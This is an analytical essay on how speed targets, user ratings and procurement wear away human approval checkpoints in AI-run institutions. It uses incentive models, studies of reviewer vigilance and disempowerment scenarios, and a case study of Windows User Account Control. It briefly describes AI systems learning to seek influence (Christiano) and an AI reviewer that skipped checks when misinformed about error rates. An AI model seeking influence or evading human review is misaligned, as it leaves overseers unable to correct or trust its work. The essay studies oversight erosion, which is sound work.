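# How Speed Targets, User Ratings and Procurement Remove Human Checkpoints from AI-Run Institutions

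## What the question is and the terms it needs

Organizations often pause a process until a person has checked it. A pharmacist checks a prescription before handing over the drug, and an editor reads an article before it is published. These checks take time, so organizations occasionally review them and drop a few. Suppose an office requires a second signature on any invoice payment above a certain size, which adds two days. Someone finds from the records that the second signer has not stopped any payments this year and proposes ending the requirement. Suppliers will be paid sooner, staff will have less to do, and nobody objects.

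The office may well be right. But its records can't show whether it is, because they include the two-day delay on every payment and omit most of the benefit of the second signature. Suppose the second signer catches one serious error or fraud every ten years on average. In about nine years out of ten, the signer will catch nothing and the signature will look useless. Some staff may also prepare payments more carefully, or decide against fraud, because they know a colleague will check, and the records don't show the errors and frauds prevented this way.

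This suggests that if an institution's scores include the delay a human check causes but omit the harm it prevents, the institution will tend over time to remove, weaken or automate its human checks. This can happen simply because people do what raises their scores, even if nobody wants the result, no official is plotting to escape supervision and no AI system is seeking power.

AI makes the problem worse because it shortens the other steps, so human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a benefits claim takes twenty days, including two for a supervisor's approval. The approval is a tenth of the wait, so a manager who wants faster claims can save more time elsewhere. If an AI system then does everything else in an hour, the same two days make up about 98% of the wait, even though the supervisor works as fast as before.

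### The terms

A *human checkpoint* is a point where a process stops until a person approves, rejects or changes what happens next, such as a second signature. The term is narrower than human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines as a deliberate activity that makes harm rarer or less severe. An engineer who watches a dashboard and can shut a system down is overseeing it, but there is no checkpoint because the system keeps running while the engineer watches.

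*Oversight friction* is the delay, effort and annoyance that a human checkpoint causes. In the invoice office, it includes the two-day delay, the signer's hour of reading and the supplier's call asking where the money is. Designers usually treat friction as a flaw, but Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that some of it is a safety feature when AI outputs shape consequential decisions.

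An *AI-run institution* is an agency, firm or army in which AI systems make and carry out most routine decisions, under people who hold formal authority. A benefits agency would qualify if AI systems read the claims, set the amounts and sent the letters while a human director still answered to a minister. Most institutions use AI much less than this, so much of the evidence has to come from organizations that use it for part of their work, or from older checks on software and paperwork.

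The term *optimization pressure* comes from machine learning, where it means how hard a training process pushes a system toward a higher score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under such pressure a system's effective objective moves away from what its developers intended. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) In an institution, optimization pressure is the steady effect of keeping whatever improves a measured score and dropping whatever lowers it, whether or not anyone intends the result. If a call centre ranks its teams by average call length and copies the fastest team's habits each quarter, its staff will probably stop reading the terms back to callers within a few years, perhaps without anyone having decided that they should.

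A *nominal checkpoint* exists on paper but rarely stops anything. If the second signer gets 300 invoices on a Friday afternoon and signs them all before going home, the signature has become nominal. Kasneci and Kasneci use a similar term, "fictional human oversight", for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgment, perhaps for lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that the reviewer needs some means of changing the outcome. A nominal checkpoint is hard to identify from its approval rate alone because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be approving without checking or may be looking at very good work. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds, an indicator they suggest, would help distinguish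 the two cases.

A working checkpoint often becomes nominal through *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this among users of Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, which by default asked for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Users approved so many requests that they no longer paid close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts.

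*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, can have the same effect without a large number of requests. A loan officer who sees "low risk" beside an application may skim the accounts and miss a figure they would have noticed without the label. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connects both problems to the volume of work that AI agents produce. Reviewers trust the outputs too much, repeated requests wear them down, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. These problems can continue for a long time before a failure reveals them.

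### Why rivalry is a separate matter

People who worry about AI displacing human judgment usually point to competition. For example, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories with a background competitive pressure to produce, in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. On this view, a firm that keeps its human reviewers loses business to one that doesn't.

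Competition can lead an institution to remove a human checkpoint, but the checkpoint is also at risk where there are no competitors. A passport office has none, but it still has a budget and a published waiting time. Its minister gets letters from people stuck at home without a passport, and none about the forged applications that examiners catch.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, show, perhaps without meaning to, how little competition adds to the explanation of why institutions cut human review. They write an institution's cost as the sum of human review effort, the volume of tasks that AI handles, and the cost of delay. They argue that competing institutions will minimize this sum while keeping up their service, first by cutting human review of routine tasks and then of less routine ones. But any manager with a fixed budget has reason to shrink the same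 sum, which has no term for the harm that review prevents. They explain that each cut looks sensible because its gain is tangible while the loss of control is diffuse, and this doesn't depend on rivals either. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, likewise expects institutions that treat human judgment as a bottleneck to drop it without malice, though the evidence comes from a simulation rather than real institutions.

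If rivalry is the only cause of the loss of human checkpoints, public offices and monopolies with secure budgets should mostly keep theirs. If measured scores are the cause, those bodies should lose them too, at least where they measure delay.

### How the pressure reaches a checkpoint, and what can happen to it

User satisfaction is the most direct channel. People rate a service soon after using it, while they still remember the extra confirmation screen. The few people the screen saved from a mistake may never find out, so they have no reason to rate the service higher.

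Time and cost targets put pressure on managers. If a permit office has to answer within thirty days and one specialist's review takes twelve of them, that review is the obvious place to save time, even if the manager doesn't think the specialist is wrong about anything.

Performance reviews affect the incentives of the person at the checkpoint. If a caseworker is appraised on the number of cases closed, sending back a doubtful file makes them look less productive than approving it. The rule can stay the same, but everyone who applies it properly gets a worse appraisal, so the checkpoint is likely to become nominal.

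Procurement differs from speed targets and user ratings because it can keep a checkpoint from being built in the first place. A buyer who scores bids on speed and price gives a better score to the vendor who left out the approval step. The buyer may never decide whether to include the step, or even learn that it was an option.

This kind of pressure on a checkpoint can have four outcomes. The institution may remove the checkpoint, as the invoice office proposes to do, or let it become nominal. It may replace the checkpoint with an *automated check*, a program or AI model that approves or blocks actions instead of a person. Or it may keep the checkpoint as a working stop.

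Removal is the easiest of these to see from outside, because somebody has to change a rule or a piece of software. A slide into nominal review is harder to see because the rule, the form and the signature stay in place. Automation is the hardest to judge. A fraud filter that reads every invoice might well catch more fraud than a tired signer, but the office would lose a person who could refuse for a reason nobody had programmed in. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the person was there for. The checkpoints that institutions keep matter just as much for the thesis. If burdensome checkpoints with few visible benefits routinely survived, the pressure against them would have to be weak, or something else would have to be holding it back.

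### Where the idea comes from

Safety researchers described a similar process long before AI agents became a concern. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described everyday work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push the work away from economic failure, and staff, who want less to do, push it away from overload. Both pressures move it toward the safety boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is, according to *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post on his diagram. Rasmussen also objected to blaming individuals after accidents. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, people never follow rules to the letter, so investigators can always find somebody who broke one.

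In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crimes, with the harder goals they stand in for, such as actually preventing crime. Trial and error works well for easily measured goals, because people can try many strategies and keep the ones that raise the number. It works much less well when nobody can quickly tell whether a strategy worked. Machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expected it to widen this gap and amplify institutions' existing preference for measurable goals. In his example, law enforcement drives down complaints and raises people's sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. He expected people to patch the measures for a while, and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that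 things had gone wrong.

The second half of his post is about AI systems that learn to seek influence, which could end in a sudden loss of control. The thesis about checkpoints depends only on the first half.

Carl Shulman raised a good objection in the discussion under Christiano's post. He argued that if people have AI that does roughly what they want, they will use it to reverse this sort of damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they can no longer reverse it, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Either way, he concluded, the halfway state won't last. Christiano had already granted in the same discussion that the period might look brief to an onlooker. It seems right that people can reverse a harm they notice, and many have noticed what chasing clicks does to a news feed. But people don't notice a missing checkpoint until something gets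 through, and those best placed to ask for it back are often the ones whose scores improved when it was removed.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned the worry into an argument about whole societies. They ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They credit voting and consumer choice in part, but give at least as much weight to the fact that economies and governments have needed people to run them. Firms need workers, who spend their wages, so the economy produces things people want. States need taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate the population and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. People at every level also have some discretion, so an official can read a rule generously or a soldier can refuse an order.

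If governments stopped needing their citizens, the closest historical comparison would be the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or a similar source. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it can be less responsive to them. If AI systems came to produce most of the wealth, a government would draw its revenue from their profits and have less reason to invest in its people. Automated security forces would remove the possibility that someone refuses an order. AI systems that drafted and interpreted the law could leave citizens unable to understand it. Elections might continue, with human politicians relying on AI for advice about what to pass and even about what the law is.

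Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that none of this requires a deliberate scheme or a power grab by AI. They also list administrative efficiency as a reason for states to automate, separately from geopolitical competition, and in their more extreme scenario governments bypass human input as "a source of error or delay". This is very close to the thesis about checkpoints. However, their argument still relies heavily on competition, since they expect institutions that keep people to lose out to institutions that don't. Their case also rests on historical comparison and reasoning about incentives, so it is difficult to check.

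The claim about checkpoints is smaller and can be tested on particular institutions. A checkpoint is a point where an institution still needs a person. If a payment can't go out until a clerk signs, the clerk can block it by declining to sign. If the institution drops the requirement, the clerk loses that small power. Evidence that offices drop signatures would not show whether many such changes would add up to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

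Efficiency does not always favour removing people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model in which workers put less effort into finding things out when an AI frequently makes the decision. An organization that values what its workers find out may therefore do best to leave the decision with them, even if the AI predicts better, and may even avoid making the AI more reliable. But the organization in that model takes the value of human effort into account when it chooses. The invoice office knew about the two days but had no figure for the value of the second signature, and the strength of the thesis depends on how common that situation is.

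## How measurement and reward can remove a useful checkpoint

Economists have known for decades that lopsided measurement like the invoice office's causes trouble. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) explain that people now apply the law more widely, and that a metric can fail in several ways when an organization pursues it too hard. The popular wording of the law comes from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities.

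Suppose the benefits agencies that answer claims fastest are also the best run, because good staff and tidy files help with both speed and accuracy. A minister notices this and sets every agency a speed target. A slow agency can catch up by hiring better staff or by dropping a check, and dropping a check is quicker. After a few years, many of the fast agencies are fast because they dropped checks, and the minister can no longer learn much about quality from speed.

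### When the employer can measure only one duty

Goodhart's law doesn't specify which part of the work will suffer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked this out for an employee with several duties. In their main example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores in basic skills have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

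The same model fits a caseworker who closes cases and also checks them. Call the effort on closing t₁ and the effort on checking t₂. Effort has a personal cost to the caseworker, C(t₁, t₂), and a value to the employer, B(t₁, t₂). The employer can't observe effort directly and has only a noisy score that depends on closing, x = t₁ + ε. Pay is a fixed salary β plus a reward α for each point of the score:

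w = β + αx

The caseworker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). If an hour of checking is exactly as tiring as an hour of closing, any positive α moves all the effort to closing, because only closing earns a reward. If the two duties compete less directly, the caseworker still does some checking, but less as α rises.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the reward that a well-informed employer should set:

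α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator matters most. B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of closing and an extra unit of checking, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking the caseworker gives up for each extra unit of closing. If a unit of closing is worth $50, a unit of checking is worth $80 and each unit of closing displaces half a unit of checking, the numerator is $50 − (0.5 × $80) = $10. The denominator shrinks the reward further if the caseworker dislikes risk (r) and the score is noisy (σ²). The other terms describe how quickly effort becomes tiring.

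Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus for speed. Homeowners' remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that such a bonus would lead the builder to neglect work the homeowner can't measure. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so their contracts often reward punctuality. The case for offering no bonus depends on people doing a fair amount of work for a flat wage, as most builders and caseworkers seem to.

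The employer in the model knows what checking is worth, so the model does not predict that checks will disappear. The employer responds by weakening the reward for speed or by splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured duty and someone else does the other. A second signer on a flat salary is roughly that arrangement. The danger arises one level up, when a manager who answers for speed decides whether to keep the second signer. That manager has one measured duty and one unmeasured duty, and whoever set the manager's target may never have considered the second signature.

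In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked engineers to double their productivity within twelve months with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that output had roughly doubled by April 2026, as had the load on each reviewer. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more code changes than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The count of merged pull requests captured the increase in output but not how review had changed.

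The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because output barely changed when the company announced the target. Output rose as individual developers took up AI tools, so the extra code might have overwhelmed the reviewers even without a target. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes also stayed flat, so the missing comments may not have been catching much. But review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a count of reversals wouldn't measure the loss of that benefit.

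### A check worth $7 million that looks like a loss

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, and one in 1,000 contains an error that will cost somebody $200,000. Those 100 errors would cause $20 million of harm. Having a reviewer read every decision before it goes out costs $30 a case and catches half the errors. The review prevents $10 million of harm for $3 million, a net benefit of $7 million a year.

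Most of that benefit goes to people outside the agency. Suppose only 10% of it shows up in the scores of the people who decide whether to keep the review, perhaps because the agency compensates a few victims and the others never learn what went wrong. The decision makers see a benefit of $1 million and a cost of $3 million, so someone can use accurate figures to argue that ending the review would save $2 million.

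The 10% is the *visible share*, the fraction of a checkpoint's benefit that shows up in the scores of those who decide whether to keep it. If they go by their scores, the review survives only when the visible share times the benefit is larger than the cost, which means

visible share > cost ÷ benefit

Here that is $3 million ÷ $10 million, or 30%. For a single case, the right-hand side is k ÷ (p × d × L), where k is the cost of checking a case, p is the error rate, d is the fraction of errors the reviewer catches and L is the loss from an error. Each review costs $30 and prevents $100 of expected harm.

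This assumes that officials see all the delay a check causes, and they may not. If newspapers blame them for every error and never for a long wait, officials may see most of a check's benefit and little of the delay. They will then keep checks that aren't worth having, so the same reasoning can also lead to red tape. The argument about lost checkpoints applies only where delay is easier to see than the harm a check prevents.

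Now suppose errors are ten times rarer, perhaps because the agency has bought a better AI system. The review prevents $1 million of harm and still costs $3 million. It loses $2 million a year even when managers count the full benefit, so the agency should drop it. Unfortunately, managers who see only a tenth of the benefit of a worthwhile review also see a $1 million benefit and a $3 million cost, so they can't tell from these figures alone which kind of review they have.

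Rare disasters make the decision even harder. Suppose the error rate stays at the lower level, but one case in a million also contains an error costing $1 billion, such as a payment instruction that empties a pension fund. With 100,000 cases a year, the agency should expect one of these errors every ten years, or an average of $100 million of harm a year. If the reviewer also catches half of them, the review prevents $51 million of harm a year and costs $3 million. It would break even if the reviewer caught only one in fifty of the huge errors.

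The visible share the review needs is now only about 6%. But in about nine years out of ten no such error occurs, and even a perfect record of everything the reviewer caught would show about $1 million, or 2% of the average benefit, so the review looks as useless as the second signature did in the invoice office.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help much. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a standard statistical rule to estimate how many cases must be checked before it is safe to stop. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below some level, a checker needs a run of error-free cases about equal to three divided by that level. For a one-in-a-million error rate, that is three million cases, or thirty years of the agency's work. The agency will probably have replaced its AI system several times by then, and each replacement would restart the count.

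Lijo also has a formula for when one person should check an AI's drafts. Checking pays only if the error rate is above

time to find an error ÷ (later cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it now)

If checking an output takes five minutes on average, repairing an error takes ten, and a missed error creates 600 minutes of work, checking saves time once the error rate exceeds about 0.85%. A reviewer who sees only a tenth of that later work will count 60 minutes instead of 600. The break-even rate then rises to 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%, so the reviewer would stop checking an AI that is wrong one time in twelve.

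Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft with two wrong figures. One spends thirty-four minutes and fixes both, while the other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks excellent if only speed is measured. Lijo then ran a similar test with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Because the reviewer was an AI with the costs spelled out in its prompt, the experiment tests the arithmetic and provides little evidence about people.

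### Why vigilance gets dearer as AI improves

So far the reviewer has gone on catching half the errors, however rare they become. People are unlikely to manage this unless someone makes it worth their while. Suppose reading a case properly takes effort that the reviewer values at $10, and a proper reading always finds an error if there is one. With one error in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who earns a reward for each catch will collect it about once in 1,000 readings. The reward has to be at least $10,000, or the reviewer does better by approving everything unread. In general,

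reward per caught error ≥ effort ÷ error rate

If the AI becomes ten times more accurate, the reward has to rise to $100,000.

The agency would pay this reward so rarely that its average cost would still be only $10 a case. It would pay more if the reward depended on whether the final output was correct, because the reviewer would also earn money on every case the AI got right unaided. To make reading worthwhile, the agency would have to pay $10,000 for every correct case, and the reviewer could collect nearly all of that money without reading anything. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under such simple pay rules the expected payment must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on how much effort the employer wants. Under cleverer rules, including random spot checks of ordinary cases, the minimum may grow more slowly, with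 the logarithm of 1/p, but it still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

Yin and colleagues build on *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, and treat its result as a special case of their own. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly describes that result as showing that more reliable AI can make human vigilance harder to reward. An article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, based on Bastani and Cachon's research, describes what a rational manager might do when oversight becomes too expensive: limit the use of AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Letting it work alone is probably the most tempting option for a manager whose targets are speed and cost, since the other two give up some of the AI's intended benefits.

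Firms might also keep their reviewers but quietly expect less of them. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. In the paper's model, to keep a worker careful, a firm must pay at least the extra effort that care takes, divided by the chance that careless work fails. If careful work takes $20 of effort, careless work takes $15, and careless work fails one time in ten, the wage must be at least $5 ÷ 0.1, or $50. If AI cuts these efforts to $16 and $6, the gap doubles and the wage must be at least $100, although both kinds of work have become easier. Some firms will then redesign the job around work that is only acceptable, even when careful work would create more value overall. A reviewer in such a job would still sign off on decisions but seldom read what they were approving.

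To keep reviewers vigilant, Cachon recommends in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that inspection be made faster and easier, so that a smaller reward justifies the effort. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors on purpose and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If an agency plants errors in one case out of fifty, a $500 bonus is enough to justify $10 of effort per case, however good the AI gets. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data with reviewers whose effort was set by a formula, so we don't yet know how real reviewers would respond. All these models also leave out pride in the work and the fear of losing a licence, which might keep a pharmacist careful even when the pay no longer justifies the effort.

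Sometimes an institution should stop asking people to check. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in the study automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. An agency that did this would remove most of its human checkpoints and might well make fewer mistakes. But the policy depends on the AI being right when it is confident, and a billion-dollar error could easily be among the cases that no person checks.

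### Why lost checkpoints may stay lost

A mistaken removal matters more because institutions tend to be slow to correct it. Every monthly report shows the time and money a check takes, but after the check is removed, there is usually little evidence for restoring it until something visibly fails. By then the agency may also have to hire and train reviewers from scratch.

Suppose an institution removes a standing check with probability 0.20 each year, and restores a missing one with probability 0.05. If s is the fraction of checks standing this year, next year's fraction is

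0.80s + 0.05(1 − s)

The share of checks in place, s, stabilizes when removals equal restorations, or 0.20s = 0.05(1 − s), which gives s = 0.20. On average, a check lasts five years and, once removed, is absent for twenty. An institution that starts with 100 checks will have about 39 after five years, 25 after ten and 20 in the long run.

The two probabilities are made up. Only their ratio affects the final number, so rates of 0.02 and 0.005 also end at 20%, but much later. If restoration were as likely as removal, half the checks would remain. The calculation also doesn't show whether the missing checks were useful. An institution that removed only useless checks might be right to keep a fifth of its original number. The ratchet does damage when the visible share is low, because useful checks are then removed along with useless ones.

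In a simulation published in March 2026, Sahoo tries to estimate how long a much larger version of this process would take, the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The simulation tracks an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations. Each year the capacity shrinks by a rate δ times the share of decisions that AI systems make without human deliberation, and by a further rate α if people don't use it. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, and the institution passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With rates of 0.03 and 0.02 this takes 40 to 50 years, and with 0.15 for both it takes 8 to 12 years.

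These timelines follow from assumed rates, which Sahoo borrows from research on outsourcing, privatization and fading skills. None of the rates comes from observing an institution hand its decisions to AI over many years. The equation has no term that would let capacity grow, so capacity has to keep falling for as long as delegation continues, and the numbers can only change the date. All three versions therefore reach the same endpoint, an agreement Sahoo finds reassuring. Sahoo also compares the model with US federal budgets, in which spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, but this covers only one country and doesn't measure human review of AI. Sahoo gives the 2007 amount as about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent well over $2 trillion that year.

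### What would count against the argument

A few burdensome checkpoints surviving in institutions that reward speed wouldn't refute the argument, especially if a law required them or if liability made the institution pay for the harm and so made more of that harm visible to it. Many checkpoints surviving without that kind of support would be strong evidence against the argument.

The argument would also be much weaker if most removals turned out to be right. When harm stays flat after a check disappears, as reversals did at the software company, the simplest explanation is that the check was no longer worth keeping. Testing this requires counting the harm before and after the removal, using records that don't depend on the scores that led to it. Even a decade of such records may not be enough to settle the question for rare disasters.

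Timing can also help test whether measurement weakens checkpoints. If it does, they should weaken after an institution starts to score speed, cost or satisfaction, and mainly in the work it scores. If they weaken just as fast where nobody measures delay, the cause may be that AI has become good enough to trust. If they weaken only after a rival has dropped its own, competition is the better explanation. If institutions restore checkpoints about as readily as they remove them, the trend is not one-way and a lost checkpoint is a temporary problem.

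Measurement can even increase the number of checks. Strathern's paper is about the "audit explosion", in which British universities came under national scrutiny for their teaching, research and administration, and procedures for evaluating performance spread. One could reply that assessors gave credit for the procedures themselves, so universities could easily see their benefit. An audit also usually reviews finished work and doesn't stop anything, so a university could gain audits while losing human checkpoints.

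Replies like these are a little too easy to make, because a defender of the argument can always say that a surviving checkpoint's benefits must have been visible. A fair test must first estimate the visible share of the benefits from the targets, appraisal rules and liabilities in force before the decision, then look at what happened to the checkpoint.

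## Windows User Account Control, 2006 to 2009

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to businesses in late 2006 and to the public in early 2007, had a feature called User Account Control (UAC) that often interrupted people to ask them to approve actions they had just started. Users complained, and Microsoft scaled UAC back in Windows 7 in 2009. The case is useful because Microsoft published figures on how people responded to the prompts and on a benefit that most users had no way of noticing.

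### What the prompt was for

Someone with administrator rights can change the computer itself, for example by installing software or turning off the firewall, while someone with a standard account needs an administrator's help to do these things. A program usually gets the rights of the person running it, so a virus that an administrator opens by mistake can turn off the firewall too.

Before Vista, most people at home used an administrator account all the time. In *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post on Microsoft's Engineering Windows 7 blog, Fathi reports that 75% of machines still had only one account, with full administrator rights. Programmers had come to assume their software would have those rights, so a lot of it didn't work on standard accounts.

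Under Vista, the owner of a new computer still had administrator rights, but programs ran without them until the owner agreed. Installing software or changing a system setting triggered a prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a technical account from July 2009, describes how the screen switched to a greyed-out picture of the desktop with a box offering to allow or cancel the action. The switch made it harder for malicious software to fake the box. An administrator could approve the action with a click, but a child or an employee with a standard account needed an administrator's password.

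Microsoft expected the prompts to become less frequent. Before Vista's release, Hiskey, the feature's lead program manager, wrote in *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* that people would see a lot of them while setting up a computer and far fewer after the first few days.

### What Microsoft measured

In Vista's first several months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, where a session ran from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours. Users had complained from the beginning, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008), and Apple made a television advert mocking the feature. One person told Microsoft that the constant requests were annoying, but that it was good the children had to ask for a password.

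Fathi's post gives figures for Vista's early months and for the period after Service Pack 1, a large update that Microsoft released in 2008:

| Measure | Early Vista | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) |
| Parts of Windows among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts | 17 | 29 |
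| Prompts approved by home users with administrator rights | 89% | 91% |

Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit, the approval fatigue described earlier. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

These results suggest that the prompt was a weak check for most people, but they don't show that it was useless. Home users still turned down about one prompt in ten, and some of those refusals may have stopped something harmful. Approvals rose slightly as prompts became rarer, which is a little surprising, since people who see fewer prompts should have more attention for each one. Perhaps the software that still caused prompts was more trustworthy, or the habit of approving had already formed.

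### Annoyance as a way to change other people's software

Microsoft also intended the prompts to stop people from working as administrators all day and to stop software companies from writing programs that needed administrator rights. Microsoft's David Cross, who was on the team that developed UAC, said at the RSA security conference in April 2008 that the company put it into Vista "to annoy users", according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008).

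Before Vista, a company that wrote a program requiring administrator rights faced almost no consequences, because nearly all of its customers already had those rights. After Vista, those customers might get a prompt every time they opened the program. They could complain or switch to a program that didn't interrupt them, and the company could end the prompts by rewriting its code. That change made all of the program's users a bit safer, including those who never read the prompts.

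This could work only if people left the prompts on. Cross said 88% of Vista users did, but Fathi admitted that the off switch was hard to find, which may be part of the reason.

The figures mostly fit this account. The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%, and Fathi credits software companies with updating their products. But Fathi also notes that people install less software and change fewer settings as their computers get older, which would reduce prompts even if companies hadn't updated anything. Microsoft counted an installer separately from the program it installed, so a drop in new installations could have lowered the count considerably.

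The list of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts is better evidence. Software from outside Microsoft fell from 33 places on the list to 21, even though Microsoft had been reducing prompts from some of the most used parts of Windows. Ageing computers don't obviously explain that shift, because their owners also change fewer Windows settings. Many companies probably did rewrite their software.

It is less clear whether software companies changed their programs because customers were annoyed. Many employers gave their staff standard accounts, so the companies already had a commercial reason to support those accounts. There was also no version of Vista without prompts for comparison. The share of sessions with a prompt fell by only a third, much less than the number of programs causing prompts, so many of the programs that stopped causing them were probably ones that few people used.

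Windows itself still accounted for about 40% of all prompts. These prompts put no pressure on outside companies, so Microsoft could reduce them without losing the benefit that Cross described.

### The quieter default in Windows 7

Vista had offered a choice between all the prompts and none. Windows 7 had four settings, listed in Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, and a control panel that made them easy to find. "Always notify" kept Vista's behaviour, and "Never notify" turned the feature off. The new default prompted people when a program tried to change the computer, but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves. The remaining setting worked like the default but didn't grey out the screen.

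Microsoft also merged some prompts that had appeared one after another, including those for file operations and for installing programs from Internet Explorer, according to its *What's New in User Account Control*. It redesigned the dialog box too, and in tests of new designs, 83% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, up from 13%. So at least part of the change was an attempt to make the remaining prompts work better.

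*Update on UAC*, DeVaan's February 2009 post on the same blog, describes the test behind the new default. Microsoft gave an early version of Windows 7 to two groups of ordinary users, one with the quieter setting and one with "Always notify". People started to find the prompts irritating when they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions with "Always notify" and about 4% with the quieter setting. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in malware infections, which Microsoft measured by how often its security software had to clean a machine.

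This is reasonable evidence that the extra prompts weren't protecting the people who saw them. It would be more convincing if DeVaan had said how many people took part or how many machines were infected. If 1% of machines picked up malware during the test, for example, two groups of 500 would have about five infections each, and the test could easily miss the effect of a setting that prevented two of them.

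The test also could not detect the prompts' effect on software companies, because both groups used the same programs, written for the whole market. If a company had fixed its program because of Vista's prompts, the people who saw fewer prompts would have received the fixed program too. Comparing users can show that a prompt annoys the people who see it, but it will miss any benefit that reaches everybody.

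User satisfaction data has the same gap, and the timing makes it worse. People were most annoyed in the first months, when the most programs caused prompts. The software improved later, but users saw only that a program no longer caused prompts, and they had no particular reason to credit the prompts that had irritated them a year earlier. If Microsoft had gone only by complaints, the obvious choice would have been to turn the prompts off.

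Microsoft didn't do that, perhaps partly because it had counted the programs that needed administrator rights. Fathi listed the decline in their number among UAC's benefits, and DeVaan also mentioned the help UAC gave developers. The new default still prompted people when other companies' software tried to change the computer, so those companies still had a reason to rewrite their programs. In terms of the earlier model, the telemetry raised the visible share of UAC's benefit, and Microsoft kept much of the benefit that the telemetry measured.

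Microsoft held itself to a looser standard than it held outside companies. An outside company could remove a prompt only by changing its program so that it no longer needed administrator rights. Microsoft could do that too, and Fathi had promised deeper changes to Windows, but it could also stop prompting users about Windows settings. Users would see fewer prompts either way, and a satisfaction score wouldn't show which method Microsoft had used.

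The case is not evidence that this happens without competition, since Apple was using the prompts to sell its own computers. DeVaan even mentioned that he had switched banks because his old one had made its online security too convoluted.

### The prompt that users asked for

In early 2009, people testing Windows 7 noticed that the new default allowed the UAC level to be changed without a prompt, because the level was itself a Windows setting. Critics objected that a malicious program already running on the computer might be able to turn off the warnings without the owner knowing.

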